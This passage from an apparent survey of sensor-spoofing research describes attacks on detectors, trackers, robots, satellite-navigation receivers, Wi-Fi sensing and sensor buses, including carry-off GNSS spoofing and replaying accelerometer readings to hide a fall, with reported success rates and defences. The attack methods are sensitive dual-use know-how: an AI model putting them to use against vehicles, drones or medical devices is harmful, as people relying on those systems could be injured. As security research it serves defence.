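| YOLOv8 | 68.0% and 31.1%; 81.9% and 37.3% | 92 | 38 | 56 of 94 |
| Faster R-CNN | 67.6% and 50.5%; 69.9% and 42.8% | 35 | 3 | 26 of 94 |
| Co-DETR | 90.3% and 88.4%; 89.1% and 87.7% | 8 | 1 | 5 of 94 |

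With every detector, the interference hid objects more often than it created them. Of the 38 phantom objects that YOLOv8 detected, 34 were trucks, and an analysis of which pixels drove its detections suggests that it mistook large areas of coloured strips for parts of a truck. In the photographs of a monitor, YOLOv8 missed 94 objects but detected only one phantom object. So whether the same kind of interference produces a phantom object depends on the scene behind it.

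The drops may be overstated. The error counts cover all 94 pairs, and the extra training used clean photographs from those same pairs, so the detectors had apparently seen the scenes before. That would raise their scores without interference. The extra training did improve results under interference, though. Before it, YOLOv8 scored only 21.0% on the disturbed street photographs and made an error caused by the attack in about 85% of them.

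In *Rainbow Artifacts from Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used much the same kind of equipment but found a different pattern. Translucent red, green and blue bands covered the whole picture, and no rows were missing. The team think it highly likely that the interference acted on the pixels before the sensor converted their charge into numbers, but they leave the exact cause open. One clue is that the bands grew farther apart as the signal's pulse frequency increased. Aliasing would have this effect if the pulse frequency were approaching the rate at which the sensor reads its rows.

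They showed 93 street scenes on a screen, placed an antenna about five centimetres from the cable and tested six detectors. The attack affected the four YOLO versions most. The recall of one fell from 0.719 to 0.513, so it went from missing about 28% of the objects to nearly half. Another version's recall fell from 0.750 to 0.555, but its precision rose from 0.736 to 0.810. It reported fewer objects, but a larger share of them were real, so monitoring only for false alarms would have shown an improvement.

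Zhang and colleagues suggested in 2024 that Co-DETR was resilient because of its transformer. The rainbow results give this only limited support, since the transformer-based detector lost about four points of recall while Faster R-CNN, which is not a transformer, lost less than one. All four YOLO versions were the smallest of their families, so the size of the network may matter as much as its design. Neither experiment separated the effects of size and design.

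### From one bad frame to a lost track

A car or a security system must match objects across frames as well as detect them in each one. A tracker does this matching, for example by identifying the pedestrian now behind the van as the one who was in front of it a second ago. Some trackers might be expected to withstand a brief disturbance, because they combine evidence from many frames.

Bouzidi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Out of Sight, Out of Track*, studied trackers that keep a list of numbers summarising each person's appearance and movement, and update it with every frame. They argue that this memory is also a weakness. If one bad frame corrupts the list, the tracker carries the corrupted version into later frames.

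Their attack aims at exactly this. If hₜ is a person's list in the current frame and hₜ₋₁ the one before, their similarity is

(hₜ · hₜ₋₁) / (‖hₜ‖ ‖hₜ₋₁‖),

which is 1 when the two point in the same direction and 0 when they have nothing in common. The attack tries to make this value small, and also to shrink hₜ towards zero. It does so by adding simulated coloured strips to the picture. A program calculates how a small change in the strips' position or width would affect the similarity, moves them in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this up to 100 times. The strips have to stay within the range that earlier physical experiments produced.

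The team also simulated the blur that appears when sound makes a camera's image stabiliser correct for shaking that never happened. Earlier researchers had demonstrated this attack on real cameras, but only against detectors that process one frame at a time.

On a standard set of street videos, strips reduced one tracker's overall score from 58.6 to 42.8 out of 100. The tracker detected people almost as well as before, with its detection score falling from 49.9 to 47.9, but it confused their identities, and its score for keeping each person's identity fell from 70.4 to 39.4. In one example, it had not recovered the original identities 15 frames later. Blur did more harm in dense crowds, where the same tracker's overall score fell from 55.1 to 36.2. Other trackers were less affected, and one that relied on a separately trained detector lost between five and seven points.

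All of this was done on a computer, and an attack in a street would face several obstacles. The calculation needs complete access to the tracker and the video. It took about three seconds per frame on a high-end graphics card, while a camera typically captures dozens of frames in that time. The attacker would also have to place strips in the positions the program calculated, and the radio experiments gave no evidence of such control. Bouzidi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not run a closed-loop test on real hardware, where the tracker's output affects what the camera sees next.

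Placing the strips precisely may matter less than this implies. In the paper's own test on a sample of the videos, five rounds of adjustment to the strips cut the score from 52.0 to 43.4, and 95 more rounds cut it only to 41.1. Crudely placed strips might therefore cause most of the drop, which a trial with a real antenna and randomly placed strips could test.

### Light that the camera handles badly

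Visible light is an in-band signal for a camera, so attacks that use it exploit how the camera handles light. The crudest attack dazzles the sensor with a strong beam, which is easy to notice, but others are more selective.

One attack uses reflections between the pieces of glass in a lens. A bright lamp at the edge of the view produces faint coloured patches, called ghosts, elsewhere in the picture. In *GhostImage*, Man, Li and Gerdes (2020) replaced the lamp with a projector and found that a ghost can carry an image, such as a stop sign. The projector can sit off to one side and still place the ghost on top of the target, so it doesn't block the camera's view of the target.

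Automatic exposure then helps the attacker. The camera reacts to the extra light by darkening the whole picture, and Man and colleagues found that the real scene dims by a factor of

E / (I + E),

where E is the light from the surroundings and I the light from the projector. If the two are equal, real objects appear half as bright, and the ghost stands out more.

At one metre, an attacker who knew the type of camera but not the classifier could create a chosen traffic sign in 41% of attempts and alter a real sign into a chosen one in 33%. At five metres the rates fell to 10% and zero, because the ghost could hold only a 2 × 2 pattern. Adding the same images digitally succeeded in 98% and 95% of attempts at one metre, so the optics caused most of the loss at that distance. Attackers who also knew the classifier could compute patterns that allowed for the distortion, and their success rate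 reached up to 100% at some distances. They did not have to keep the change small, since people do not normally look at these pictures. In the basic trials, the researchers cut out the ghost themselves before passing it to the classifier. A complete system would first have to find the ghost, as a detector did in one demonstration.

When a camera exposes its image row by row, a lamp that flickers faster than the frame rate brightens some rows and leaves others dark, which produces stripes. The attacker can vary the brightness from row to row but not within a row. Researchers have used these stripes to make detectors miss objects and to fake the colour of a traffic light.

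The newest of these attacks targets high dynamic range (HDR) imaging. In a scene with deep shadow and bright sky, many cameras take a short exposure for the bright parts and a longer one for the dark parts, then merge them. The merge works only if the lighting stays the same across the exposures. In *Lights, Camera, Attack*, Domeke, Kühr and colleagues (2026) used a pulsing lamp to break that condition. A long exposure usually catches more of the pulses than a short one, so the exposures give inconsistent measurements of the scene's brightness.

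Adding light can make the merged picture darker. In a dim room, half of an iPhone 16 Pro's frames were at least 80% darker than under a steady lamp of the same measured brightness. About a third of a home security camera's frames were that dark, and in all ten trials the camera switched on its own spotlight or infrared lamp as if it were in the dark. It never did so under steady or randomly timed light. Other cameras brightened the picture or lost contrast in one area. A camera with HDR turned off also gave some dark frames, although only 1% of them were at least 80% darker, so merging is probably not the whole explanation.

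In simulation, the effect dropped sharply beyond about ten metres and nearly disappeared by day. The team also aimed the lamp from three metres straight ahead at a parked car running OpenPilot, a driver-assistance program. In 23% of the frames, the area around a traffic cone was at least 50% darker than it should have been. The program's screen showed neither the green line that marks a planned path nor the red one that had marked the path as blocked. A pedestrian, unlike the cone, appeared brighter. Domeke and colleagues say they have shown only a degraded picture, not a failure of object detection or of the car's control.

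### Heat and thermal cameras

Thermal cameras are appealing for driving at night or in fog because people and animals are usually warmer than their surroundings. A thermal camera must compress thousands of raw intensity levels into the 256 that a detector normally receives, and it must keep recalibrating as its own parts warm up. Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues found in *The Heat is On* (2026) that an ordinary heat lamp can disrupt both processes.

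The squeezing normally gives more of the 256 levels to common temperatures to keep small differences visible. But when temperatures in the scene vary widely, the scale becomes linear. Suppose such a scene runs from 10 to 40 degrees and a pedestrian is five degrees warmer than the wall behind. On a linear scale, about 42 levels separate the two. If a lamp at 210 degrees comes into view, the scale must cover 200 degrees instead of 30, and only about six levels separate them, so the pedestrian becomes hard to distinguish from the wall.

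An attacker can also exploit the camera's recalibration, though this takes longer to have an effect. Every few minutes the camera adjusts each pixel to cancel out drift. If a warm, person-shaped object stays in view during the adjustment, as when a car waits at a traffic light, the correction preserves its outline. The shape can then appear in the picture minutes after the attacker has removed the object. The team also found that thermal lenses produce ghost images in the shape of the heat source.

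The researchers tested three cameras and five models, two of which combined thermal and ordinary images. The fading effect cut mAP for pedestrians by up to 50%, and by 45% for the combined models. When the researchers drove past their lamps at up to 40 kilometres an hour, the detectors missed pedestrians in up to 100% of cases and reported false obstacles in up to 91%. The attack required no access to the models. These results are stronger than those for coloured strips in one respect, because the camera was moving and the heat source was part of a real scene. Changes to the camera's processing reduced the 50% loss to 4%.

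Another attack puts a false pattern of heat in front of a thermal camera without interfering with the camera's processing. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?* (2026), a survey of thermal attacks on vehicles, cites a board of light bulbs, costing about five dollars, that cut one detector's average precision for pedestrians by 34.5% in recorded video. It also warns that a car may rely most on its thermal camera when its ordinary camera detects nothing, and a false heat image could then determine the outcome by itself.

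### Robots that act on what they see

The models in these experiments label or follow objects, while vision-language-action models turn camera images and an instruction directly into a robot's movements. These models don't produce an intermediate list of detected objects to check, so researchers judge an attack by whether the robot completes its task.

In *Phantom Menace*, Lu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested robot-control models against lasers, electromagnetic interference and ultrasound aimed at the robot's cameras and microphones. They combined physical attacks with simulation to cover many models, tasks and attack strengths. They found significant weaknesses, which varied with the task and the model's design. A robot gripping a small object probably has less room for error than one moving towards a large object. The team also trained models on images with simulated sensor attacks, and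 report that this made the models more robust without harming their normal performance.

Watanabe, Sato and Yoshioka (2026), in *Lights, Camera, Malfunction*, computed lighting patterns that disrupted robots' tasks. They also examined the usual defence, training the model on altered images, and found that it can make the model robust to lighting but unable to distinguish colours. Such a model might withstand an attacker's lamp but still pick up the wrong cup when someone asks for the red one.

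## How can counterfeit radio signals mislead devices that locate, sense or collect readings?

Counterfeit radio signals use the frequency band the receiver is designed to pick up, and they exploit no defect in it. How the receiver uses the signal determines what an attacker can falsify. A satellite-navigation receiver measures when signals arrive, a Wi-Fi sensing system measures how a room has altered them, and an ordinary wireless link carries a reading that another device has already taken.

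### Taking over a satellite-navigation receiver

Each navigation satellite continuously broadcasts its position and the time of transmission. A receiver compares that time with the time of arrival and multiplies the difference by the speed of light to get its distance from the satellite. The satellites carry atomic clocks, but the receiver's cheap clock is wrong by some unknown amount b. This adds the same error to every distance, and engineers call the results pseudoranges:

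ρᵢ = ‖p − sᵢ‖ + c·b

In this equation, p is the receiver's position, sᵢ is the position of satellite i, and c is the speed of light. The receiver needs at least four satellites because there are four unknowns, the three coordinates of p and the clock error b, as Ranganathan, Ólafsdóttir and Capkun explain in *SPREE* (2016). The timing must be very exact because light travels 300 metres in a microsecond.

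Each satellite transmits its own repeating code, which the receiver uses to measure the signal's arrival time. The receiver generates a copy of the code and shifts it in time until it matches the incoming signal. The match peaks sharply at the correct delay, and a tracking loop follows this peak as the satellite and receiver move.

The civilian codes are public, so anyone can generate them. The genuine signals are also so weak that a nearby transmitter can easily overpower them. *SemperFi* (2021) gives their typical power at the ground as −127.5 dBm, less than a millionth of a billionth of a watt.

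Delaying all the signals equally changes the receiver's computed time but not its position, because the calculation absorbs the delay into the clock error, b. To move the computed position 100 metres east, an attacker must make the signal of a satellite low in the east arrive a third of a microsecond early and that of a satellite low in the west a third of a microsecond late. The timing of a signal from directly overhead hardly changes. An attacker can also leave the timing alone and falsify the satellite positions in the message.

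A crude attacker transmits at high power. The receiver may then lose the genuine signals and jump to a new position, which is easy to notice. A carry-off attack, which Ranganathan and colleagues call a seamless takeover, avoids the jump. The attacker first sends weak copies that match the genuine signals in content and arrive at the antenna at the same moment. The attacker then raises the power until the receiver's tracking loop follows the counterfeit peak. The position is still correct because this peak lies on top of the genuine one. Finally, the attacker gradually shifts the timing, and the loop follows the stronger peak away from the true delay.

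Lining up the two peaks is difficult. *A GPS spoofing detection and classification correlator-based technique using the LASSO* (2020) describes a version that matches the genuine radio wave to within centimetres. The attacker must know exactly where the antenna is, so this version suits a fixed installation better than a phone in someone's pocket. *Time Synchronization Attack in Smart Grid-Part I* (2012) describes a less exacting method, in which the attacker starts with a stronger peak at slightly the wrong delay and moves it slowly until it crosses the genuine peak and captures the loop. Both versions leave the genuine peak in place. The receiver that Ranganathan and colleagues built looks for this second peak, and in their tests an attacker could shift the position it calculated by at most one kilometre.

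Tests on phones have given mixed results, which Argo, Nardin and colleagues (2026) review in *GNSS Spoofing in Mobile Devices*. In one study, three Android phones tracked forged signals but often left them out of the position calculation. The researchers suspected that genuine signals on a second frequency and positioning from Wi-Fi and mobile networks had protected the phones. The same team then tested 18 devices, jamming the genuine signals first and setting the false position 12 kilometres away instead of 144. The devices were much more vulnerable, but the team had changed too many conditions at once to show which mattered most. Phones can also pick up forged signals by accident. At a 2017 conference, a simulator that someone had failed to switch off properly gave phones within about ten metres the wrong date or time.

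In another experiment in the survey, phones still reported their true position while tracking some forged signals. Phones that share raw measurements to improve each other's accuracy could therefore pass on false ones. Android has no built-in check for forged satellite signals, according to Argo and colleagues, but since version 7 it has let apps read the raw measurements and run their own checks.

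### How a Wi-Fi signal records movement

Wi-Fi sensing can detect a fall without a wearable, because a moving body changes the radio signals that already fill a room. A Wi-Fi receiver has to measure such changes anyway in order to decode data. The transmitter starts each packet with pilot symbols, whose values the receiver knows in advance, and spreads them over many narrow frequency bands called subcarriers. If it sends X(k) on subcarrier k, the receiver gets

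Y(k) = H(k)·X(k) + noise,

and dividing Y(k) by X(k) gives an estimate of H(k), the Wi-Fi channel state. H(k) is a complex number. Its magnitude shows how much the surroundings weakened the signal, and its angle shows how far they shifted the phase of the wave.

The signal reaches the receiver along several paths, some direct and some by way of walls, furniture and people. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *WiAdv*, write the channel state at frequency f and time t as the sum of these paths:

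H(f, t) = Σ αₗ·e^(−j2πfτₗ)

Path l weakens the signal by αₗ and delays it by τₗ. If a path's length changes at speed v, its term in the sum rotates f·v/c times a second. At 5 GHz, the term for a path that grows by one metre a second rotates about 17 times a second.

Suppose the direct path contributes 1 to the sum and the reflection from a walking person contributes 0.2. The magnitude of H is 1.2 when the two waves are in step and 0.8 when they oppose each other, and it swings between these values 17 times a second. Breathing moves the chest too little for a full swing, but it causes a small change that repeats with every breath.

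A model receives these values for many subcarriers, antennas and moments. Each sample in one common laboratory dataset has 85,500 numbers, covering 3 antenna channels, 114 subcarriers and 250 moments. A network learns which patterns in these numbers go with walking, falling or sitting down. Other systems first calculate how fast the signal fluctuates at each moment and give the model those rates instead.

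### Changing the channel state through the air

Nothing in H identifies what produced each path, so an attacker can add one. In *WiAdv*, the attacker's device receives the Wi-Fi signal and immediately retransmits it with a strength A and an added phase θ. The receiver then measures

H′(k) = H(k) + A·e^(jθ)·Hₐ(k),

where Hₐ(k) describes the route through the attacker's device. Rotating θ 17 times a second imitates a reflection whose path is changing by a metre a second. *Secure Communications, Sensing, and Computing Towards Next-Generation Networks* (2026) describes the same principle for radio sensing in general: a false delay changes the apparent distance of an object, a false frequency shift its speed, and false phases its direction.

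*RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025), a survey, counts *WiAdv* as the first study of physical adversarial attacks on Wi-Fi gesture recognition. *WiAdv* attacked a system that recognises six gestures, which gives 30 ways to pass one gesture off as another, without any knowledge of the system's model. A simple strategy found a usable signal for 63.3% of these pairs, and a more elaborate one for 93.3%. In tests with 15 volunteers, signals from the simple strategy worked 73.64% of the time and those from the elaborate one 70.35%. If every pair counts equally and pairs without a signal count as failures, the overall success rates are about 47% and 66%.

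An attacker can also change the pilot symbols instead of adding a path. *Practical Adversarial Attack on WiFi Sensing Through Unnoticeable Communication Packet Perturbation* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the attacker has installed altered firmware on the Wi-Fi router. If the router sends α(k)·X(k) and the receiver still divides by X(k), its estimate becomes α(k)·H(k). The team chose values of α that worked across many activities and barely disturbed ordinary data traffic. In experiments with 35 participants, the attack succeeded 90.47% of the time against activity recognition and 83.83% against user authentication. These rates are higher than those for *WiAdv*, but this attack requires control of the transmitter.

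*Security Analysis of WiFi-based Sensing Systems* (2024) presents one type of interfering signal that works on different models and tasks. The signal reduced accuracy by 79.6% in activity recognition, 78.4% in indoor localisation, 68.3% in user authentication and 65.2% in breathing monitoring. Reducing accuracy is easier than making a model report a gesture the attacker has chosen, because any wrong answer reduces accuracy.

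### The University College London evaluation

The attacks above used different systems and measures of success, so it is hard to tell which models are most at risk. In *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing* (CSI stands for channel state information), Gopalakrishnan and Hailes (2025) ran the same attacks on five kinds of neural network and four datasets. Two datasets come from a laboratory, one with 1,200 samples of six activities and one with 840 samples of 14 people. The other two come from everyday settings with commercial devices, one with 22,636 samples of five activities and one with 11,485 samples of five people.

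The simplest network, an MLP, connects every input number to its first layer without any assumption about time or frequency. LeNet is a small image-recognition network, and ResNet18 is a deep one. BiLSTM processes each sample as a sequence in time, and TimeSformer uses the attention mechanism of transformers. Without an attack, the networks' F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, ranged from 76.5% to 100%.

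In a *white-box* attack, the attacker knows the model completely and computes a separate change for each sample. In a *transfer* attack, the attacker computes the change on one model and uses it against another. A *universal* attack applies one change to every sample. The perturbation budgets (p = 2) were 1%, 10%, 32% and 56% of the size of the input, and the universal attack used only 32%.

An unconstrained attack can change one subcarrier at one instant without changing its neighbours, which a real radio signal could hardly do. The researchers therefore repeated each attack with physical constraints that spread every change over neighbouring subcarriers, smoothed it over time and kept it consistent between antennas. In the white-box and transfer attacks, they also penalised samples that looked unlike the recorded data.

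| Success rate without → with physical constraints | Activities, laboratory | Activities, everyday settings | Identity, laboratory | Identity, everyday settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | 53.5% → 27.1% | 75.4% → 19.3% | 8.2% → 7.0% | 2.2% → 5.4% |
| Transfer | 8.8% → 3.5% | 14.4% → 5.0% | 0.8% → 0.8% | 0.0% → 0.1% |
| Universal | 59.1% → 30.3% | 72.3% → 20.5% | 0.6% → 0.1% | 10.9% → 0.1% |

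The constraints cut the success of every attack on activity recognition by about half or more. They also made the attacks slower to compute. Against one model, the time per sample rose from 11.5 to 47.3 milliseconds while the success rate fell from 98.4% to 30.3%. Results varied widely around the averages, depending on the model and budget. In the white-box attacks on laboratory activities, the success rate was 3.0% with a 1% budget and 64.8% with a 56% budget.

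Gopalakrishnan and Hailes conclude that identification is much more resistant to attack than activity recognition, but their design makes this difficult to establish because the attacks on the two tasks had different goals. An attack on activity recognition succeeded if it produced any wrong label, while an attack on identification had to make the model name a particular other person. The second goal is harder to achieve on any model, which may explain part of the gap.

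Oddly, the table shows a higher white-box success rate for identity in everyday settings with constraints (5.4%) than without them (2.2%), although the unconstrained attacker could make all the same changes. The search must have missed some changes that would have worked, and the other low rates may be too low for the same reason.

White-box attacks succeeded least often against the MLP, averaging 4.2% on laboratory activities and 29.0% on everyday ones, compared with 57.8% and 63.0% against ResNet18. These results support the paper's claim that greater model capacity does not guarantee robustness. They do not show that smaller models are safer, because the MLP, though simple in structure, had up to 96 million parameters, more than any of the other models. LeNet resisted universal attacks better than the MLP on both activity datasets, where these attacks succeeded against the MLP 34.3% and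 46.4% of the time.

The researchers tested two defences against a strong white-box attack with a 32% budget. Adversarial training left the models with 36.3% accuracy on laboratory activities and 9.0% on everyday ones. Randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of the input and takes the most common answer, left them with 28.6% and 22.5% respectively. Both defences kept accuracy on identity above 97%. The researchers had prepared the models with a budget of 10%, so the test attack was about three times as large as any used in training.

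Smoothing also mathematically guarantees that no change below a certain size can alter the answer. This guarantee covered correct answers on 82.1% of the laboratory activity samples, while only 28.6% stayed correct under the attack. The guarantee presumably applies only to changes much smaller than those the attack made.

The defences somewhat reduce accuracy on untouched data. On everyday activities, accuracy was 84.4% after adversarial training and 77.8% after smoothing, compared with an average F1 score of 87% for the original models. Smoothing also takes longer because it needs many predictions for each answer. The paper estimates that one prediction on a small device takes 446 milliseconds with LeNet and 1.12 milliseconds with the MLP. At those speeds, processing a hundred noisy copies would take LeNet about 45 seconds, which is too slow for a fall alarm. The MLP would take about a tenth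 of a second, but it needs more than three times the memory.

All of these attacks changed the stored channel state after the receiver had measured it, so none of the success rates comes from an attack transmitted over the air.

### Replaying a person who is not there

The most recent over-the-air attack makes no attempt to stay within a small budget. Kortz, Natarajkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Spoofing Wireless Sensing with Metasurface-based Physical Deepfakes*, used a flat panel about 36 by 25 centimetres with 256 small reflectors. Each reflector can return the Wi-Fi wave either unchanged or inverted. The channel state then has three parts:

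H = H(static) + H(event) + H(panel)

In an empty room the middle part is zero. The attacker records someone walking or waving, then looks for panel settings that make H(panel) resemble that part at each moment. There are 2²⁵⁶ possible settings, far too many to try, so the team trained a neural network to predict the effect of a setting and used it to search for good ones. Even a flawless model would accept a good enough copy because the measurement itself resembles a real event, whereas an adversarial example exploits a weakness in the model.

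To choose the panel's settings, the attacker must know how the panel affects a receiver they cannot read. In one test, the team put an eavesdropping antenna in the room at the mirror position of the victim's antenna. The victim's classifier then assigned 58% of the false activities to the intended class. Chance would give 20%, and the classifier was 92% accurate on genuine recordings. In a second test, the team built a copy of the setup in a different room, and the rate fell to 34%. The attacker's genuine recordings from that room were classified with only 46.7% accuracy, so much of the drop came from the recordings rather than the panel.

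Breathing was easier to fake. Many Wi-Fi devices report the channel state back to the transmitter without encryption, and some sensing systems use these reports as their input, so an attacker can overhear exactly the data the victim uses. The team recorded a person breathing ten times a minute and replayed the pattern with the panel. Three published methods estimated the replayed rate at 9.8, 10.0 and 10.2 breaths a minute.

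The attacker has to enter the room to place the panel near the Wi-Fi devices, and moving the furniture afterwards can make the panel's settings useless. The team also assumed that nothing else was moving, so they showed that the panel can fake an event but not that it can hide a real one. However, someone who has stopped breathing is also motionless, so a panel that imitated steady breathing could in principle hide the fact that they had stopped.

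### Forged and replayed readings

A sensor that sends its readings as messages is easier to imitate than a gesture, because the attacker can put any reading in a forged message. The forged tyre-pressure warnings described earlier worked this way. In 2010, Rouf, Miller and colleagues found that the wheel sensors' messages carried a fixed ID number for each sensor and that the car did not authenticate them. The team sent forged messages to a moving car from another car nearby.

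An attacker may not need to understand a message to misuse it. In 2016 the security company Rapid7 reported that an insulin pump and its handheld blood-glucose meter communicated over an unencrypted radio link. The messages had no sequence numbers or timestamps, so an attacker could record a command for a dose of insulin and resend it later.

Message authentication prevents attackers from forging sensor readings. The sensor and the receiver share a secret key K, and the sensor attaches a short tag that it computes from K and the reading. The receiver repeats the calculation and rejects the message if the tags differ. An attacker without K cannot compute a valid tag for a new message or an altered one.

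This does not stop replay, because a recorded message still has a valid tag. Suppose the older man's fall detector sends "no fall" once a minute. An attacker could record one of these messages and, after he falls, jam the alarm and repeat the recording. To prevent this, the sensor includes a counter i in the calculation,

tag = F(K, reading, i),

and the receiver rejects any counter value it has already seen. An attacker could still block a message and deliver it an hour later, when its counter value would be new to the receiver. The receiver therefore also needs a time limit, and it has to treat a long silence as a fault.

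Some products have authentication but do not always use it. In *BLESA* (2020), Wu, Nan and colleagues showed that the standard for Bluetooth Low Energy, which is common in wearables, made authentication optional when two paired devices reconnected, and that some software failed to enforce it properly. An attacker could therefore imitate a known sensor and send false data to a phone, even if the phone and the real sensor had paired securely.

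Wi-Fi sensing needs a different form of authentication because its input is the pilot symbols, which are publicly known. The transmitter also has to announce a sensing measurement in advance, which gives an attacker time to send forged pilots. *Backward-Compatible Tag-Based PHY Authentication for Secure WLAN Sensing* (Zerrari, Bendaimi and Arslan, 2026) proposes adding a faint pattern to the pilots. The transmitter computes the pattern from a secret key and a counter, so the pattern and the subcarriers that carry it change with every packet, and a replayed packet fails authentication.

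In simulation, the receiver recognised 95% of genuine packets when the signal was ten times as strong as the noise. The researchers set the threshold so that 5% of packets without a valid pattern would also pass, but a convincing false movement would need many forged packets in a row to get through. Older receivers not designed to check for the pattern can still use the pilots, with a slightly larger error in H.

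The pattern proves that the pilots came from the right transmitter, but not which route they took through the room. The relay in *WiAdv* and the reflecting panel both use the genuine signal after it leaves the transmitter, so the signal on the false path would also carry a valid pattern.

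## What can an attacker change with access to the hardware?

An attacker with access to the wires between a sensor and its processor can choose the readings directly. Sound, light and radio waves give only indirect control, because the sensor's parts alter whatever reaches them. Attacking the wires requires no flaw in the transducer, but the false readings must arrive in a form the processor accepts. Most of these attacks require opening the device or handling its parts, but a few do not. Radio waves can disturb wires inside a closed case, and a hacked computer elsewhere in a car can reach the camera's network.

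### On the wires between sensor and processor

The fall detector's processor collects accelerations over an I2C bus. More and colleagues describe five positions from which an attacker could interfere with such a bus:

- An *interposer that changes responses* reads the genuine sensor on one side and gives the processor different answers on the other.
- An *interposer that changes commands* alters what the processor tells the sensor, such as how often to take a sample.
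- A *parallel controller* joins the existing wires without cutting them and sends commands of its own.
- A *substitute sensor* takes the place of the genuine one.
- A *compromised processor* runs the attacker's software, which can change the sensor's settings or rewrite readings in memory.

If the genuine sensor stays connected, it responds at the same time as the attacker's device and the two signals collide. The attacker can prevent this by cutting the wires and placing an interposer between the cut ends. The interposer can then change a value without changing the address, number of bytes or timing.

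More and colleagues list seven kinds of manipulation and predict where evidence of each would first appear.

| Manipulation | What the attacker does | Where evidence should first appear |
|---|---|---|
| Injection | Adds a forged transfer | Wires on the processor's side |
| Modification | Changes values but keeps the address and length | Wires on the processor's side, or its memory |
| Replay | Sends earlier readings again | Possibly nowhere on the bus |
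| Timing | Delays or withholds readings | Wires on the processor's side |
| Configuration | Changes the sensor's settings, or makes its queue return old samples | Wires on the sensor's side, if an interposer alters the command |
| Removal | Disconnects the sensor | Wires on the processor's side |
| Substitution | Installs a device that answers at the same address | Possibly nowhere in the digital data |

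The configuration row shows why a monitor's position matters. If the processor sends a command for 100 samples a second and an interposer changes it to 25, a monitor next to the processor records only the original command. The sensor then takes samples 40 milliseconds apart, so the short peak of an impact can fall between two of them.

The researchers built an interposer for an optical heart-rate sensor and measured how much it slowed the readings when passing on genuine data. The median time per reading rose 0.842%, from 935.375 to 943.250 microseconds, and the processor still got a reading every 20 milliseconds. To keep up, the interposer polled the sensor about 170 times a second on its own schedule and answered each request with its latest sample, which was never more than six milliseconds old.

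Firmware that only requires a reading every 20 milliseconds would not detect the delay, and the timing measures in the team's detector showed no deviation either. A more precise check might detect it, because the added 7.9 microseconds is far more than the duration's normal variation of 0.05 microseconds. That check would need a measurement of the device's timing from before the attack.

In the same test, the detector wrongly flagged all 16 windows of genuine data because its baseline came from another session, when the light on the sensor was different. More and colleagues conclude that such comparisons need a baseline from the same session. They give no detection rate.

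### A fall that never reaches the processor

A simple way to defeat the fall detector is to replay old readings. While the older man sits in his chair, an interposer stores one minute of acceleration readings, which takes 36,000 bytes at 100 readings a second and six bytes per reading. When he falls, the interposer sends the processor the stored readings instead of the new ones.

When an attacker replays old accelerometer readings, the firmware receives the right number of bytes from the right address at the right time. The values are plausible because a working accelerometer measured them on the same person. The magnitude stays near 1 g, all the impact symbols are low, and the model correctly classifies the data as containing no fall. A counter on the wireless message doesn't detect the replay, because the device adds it after the processor has accepted the old readings.

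If the interposer played the same minute of recorded data twice, monitoring software could look for the exact repetition, since a real sensor's noise does not repeat over thousands of readings. If the recording plays only once, the software can look for a repetition only if it has kept the original readings.

Messages between a car's control units have the same weakness. *Deterministic Runtime-Adaptive CAN Routing Diversity for Replay Attack Mitigation* (2026) points out that replayed messages often keep valid identifiers, structure and timing.

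### Putting a sensor to sleep

An attacker can also change the sensor's settings instead of its readings. Many motion sensors have a sleep mode to save power, and they accept a correctly formed command without checking who sent it. In *Sensor Deprivation Attacks for Stealthy UAV Manipulation*, Erba, Castellanos and colleagues (2024) used this mode against the motion sensors that keep drones stable.

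The first attack used a small computer connected to the bus as a parallel controller. The computer waited until the wires were idle, then sent a sleep command, and the sensor stopped answering normally.

Radio interference produced the same result on a laboratory bench. A processor sent the sensor a harmless configuration command, but an 800-microsecond burst of interference changed some of the bits on the wire, and the sensor stored the sleep setting instead.

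The burst corrupted a configuration command that the processor was already sending. During flight, a drone's processor mostly requests readings, so an attacker would probably have to corrupt one of the rarer configuration commands or turn a request into one. The experiment shows that an attacker can change a setting without contact, but not that this would work on a passing drone.

Sensors differ in what they send the processor afterwards. Erba and colleagues tested four types on flight-control boards lying on a table. One sent nothing, and the flight software stopped estimating the drone's orientation. Another kept sending the same impossible values, which led the software to calculate that the motionless board was flipping over. In a separate test, a small drone crashed from a hover after its motion sensor entered sleep mode.

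The team also emulated these effects for one second at a time in a flight simulator, with 11 flights for each.

| Data reaching the flight software | Outcome of 11 simulated flights |
|---|---|
| None | 11 crashes without an alarm |
| A constant false value | 11 crashes, each after an alarm |
| Random values | 5 crashes without an alarm, 3 crashes after one, 3 completed flights |
| The last genuine value, repeated | 11 emergency landings after an alarm |

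The simulator's ordinary safety check raised an alarm in 25 of the 44 attacked flights, although the paper describes the attack as stealthy. Whether the attack goes unnoticed therefore depends partly on how the sensor behaves in sleep mode, which the attacker does not choose.

The setting remains after the radio signal stops, which helps the attacker. If the fall detector's accelerometer went to sleep and kept repeating its last value from when the man was sitting still, the magnitude would stay at 1 g through any later fall. But software could easily detect that 300 successive readings were identical.

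### Replacing or altering a camera's picture

A phone's processor has no better evidence of where camera data came from than it has for motion-sensor data. In feed substitution, an attacker replaces the sensor's output with another stream. Jang (2025) explains in *Signing Right Away* that the standard MIPI CSI-2 camera link sends raw pixels without encryption or authentication. Commercial converters can output ordinary video in this link's format, so an attacker who connects one in place of the camera can feed the phone any recording or computer-generated scene.

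The processor accepts the substitute because it arrives on the camera's wires in the right format. The checksum described earlier doesn't prevent this, because a converter can calculate a correct checksum for false pixels. An authenticated link would let the processor reject the converter.

A completely false scene may not match the device's other sensor readings, so an attacker may prefer to alter the real data. In *A Human-in-the-Middle Attack against Object Detection Systems*, Wu, Rowlands and Wahlström (2022) placed a small computer between a USB camera and an object detector. The computer added the same faint pattern, called a universal perturbation, to every picture.

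The researchers needed access to the detector's internal parameters to compute the pattern. They started with no change and repeatedly adjusted the pixels in the direction that increased the detector's confidence in false objects. Adjusting them the other way makes real objects disappear. Once the pattern was ready, the device on the cable needed no further information about the scene.

This attack is as precise as changing the stored input, but it leaves the detector's computer untouched. An interposer on a phone's camera link would have to work faster. Wu and colleagues report that Liu and colleagues injected strips into a MIPI link, but hardware limits restricted the strips to a single colour.

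### Inserting a stop sign through a car's network

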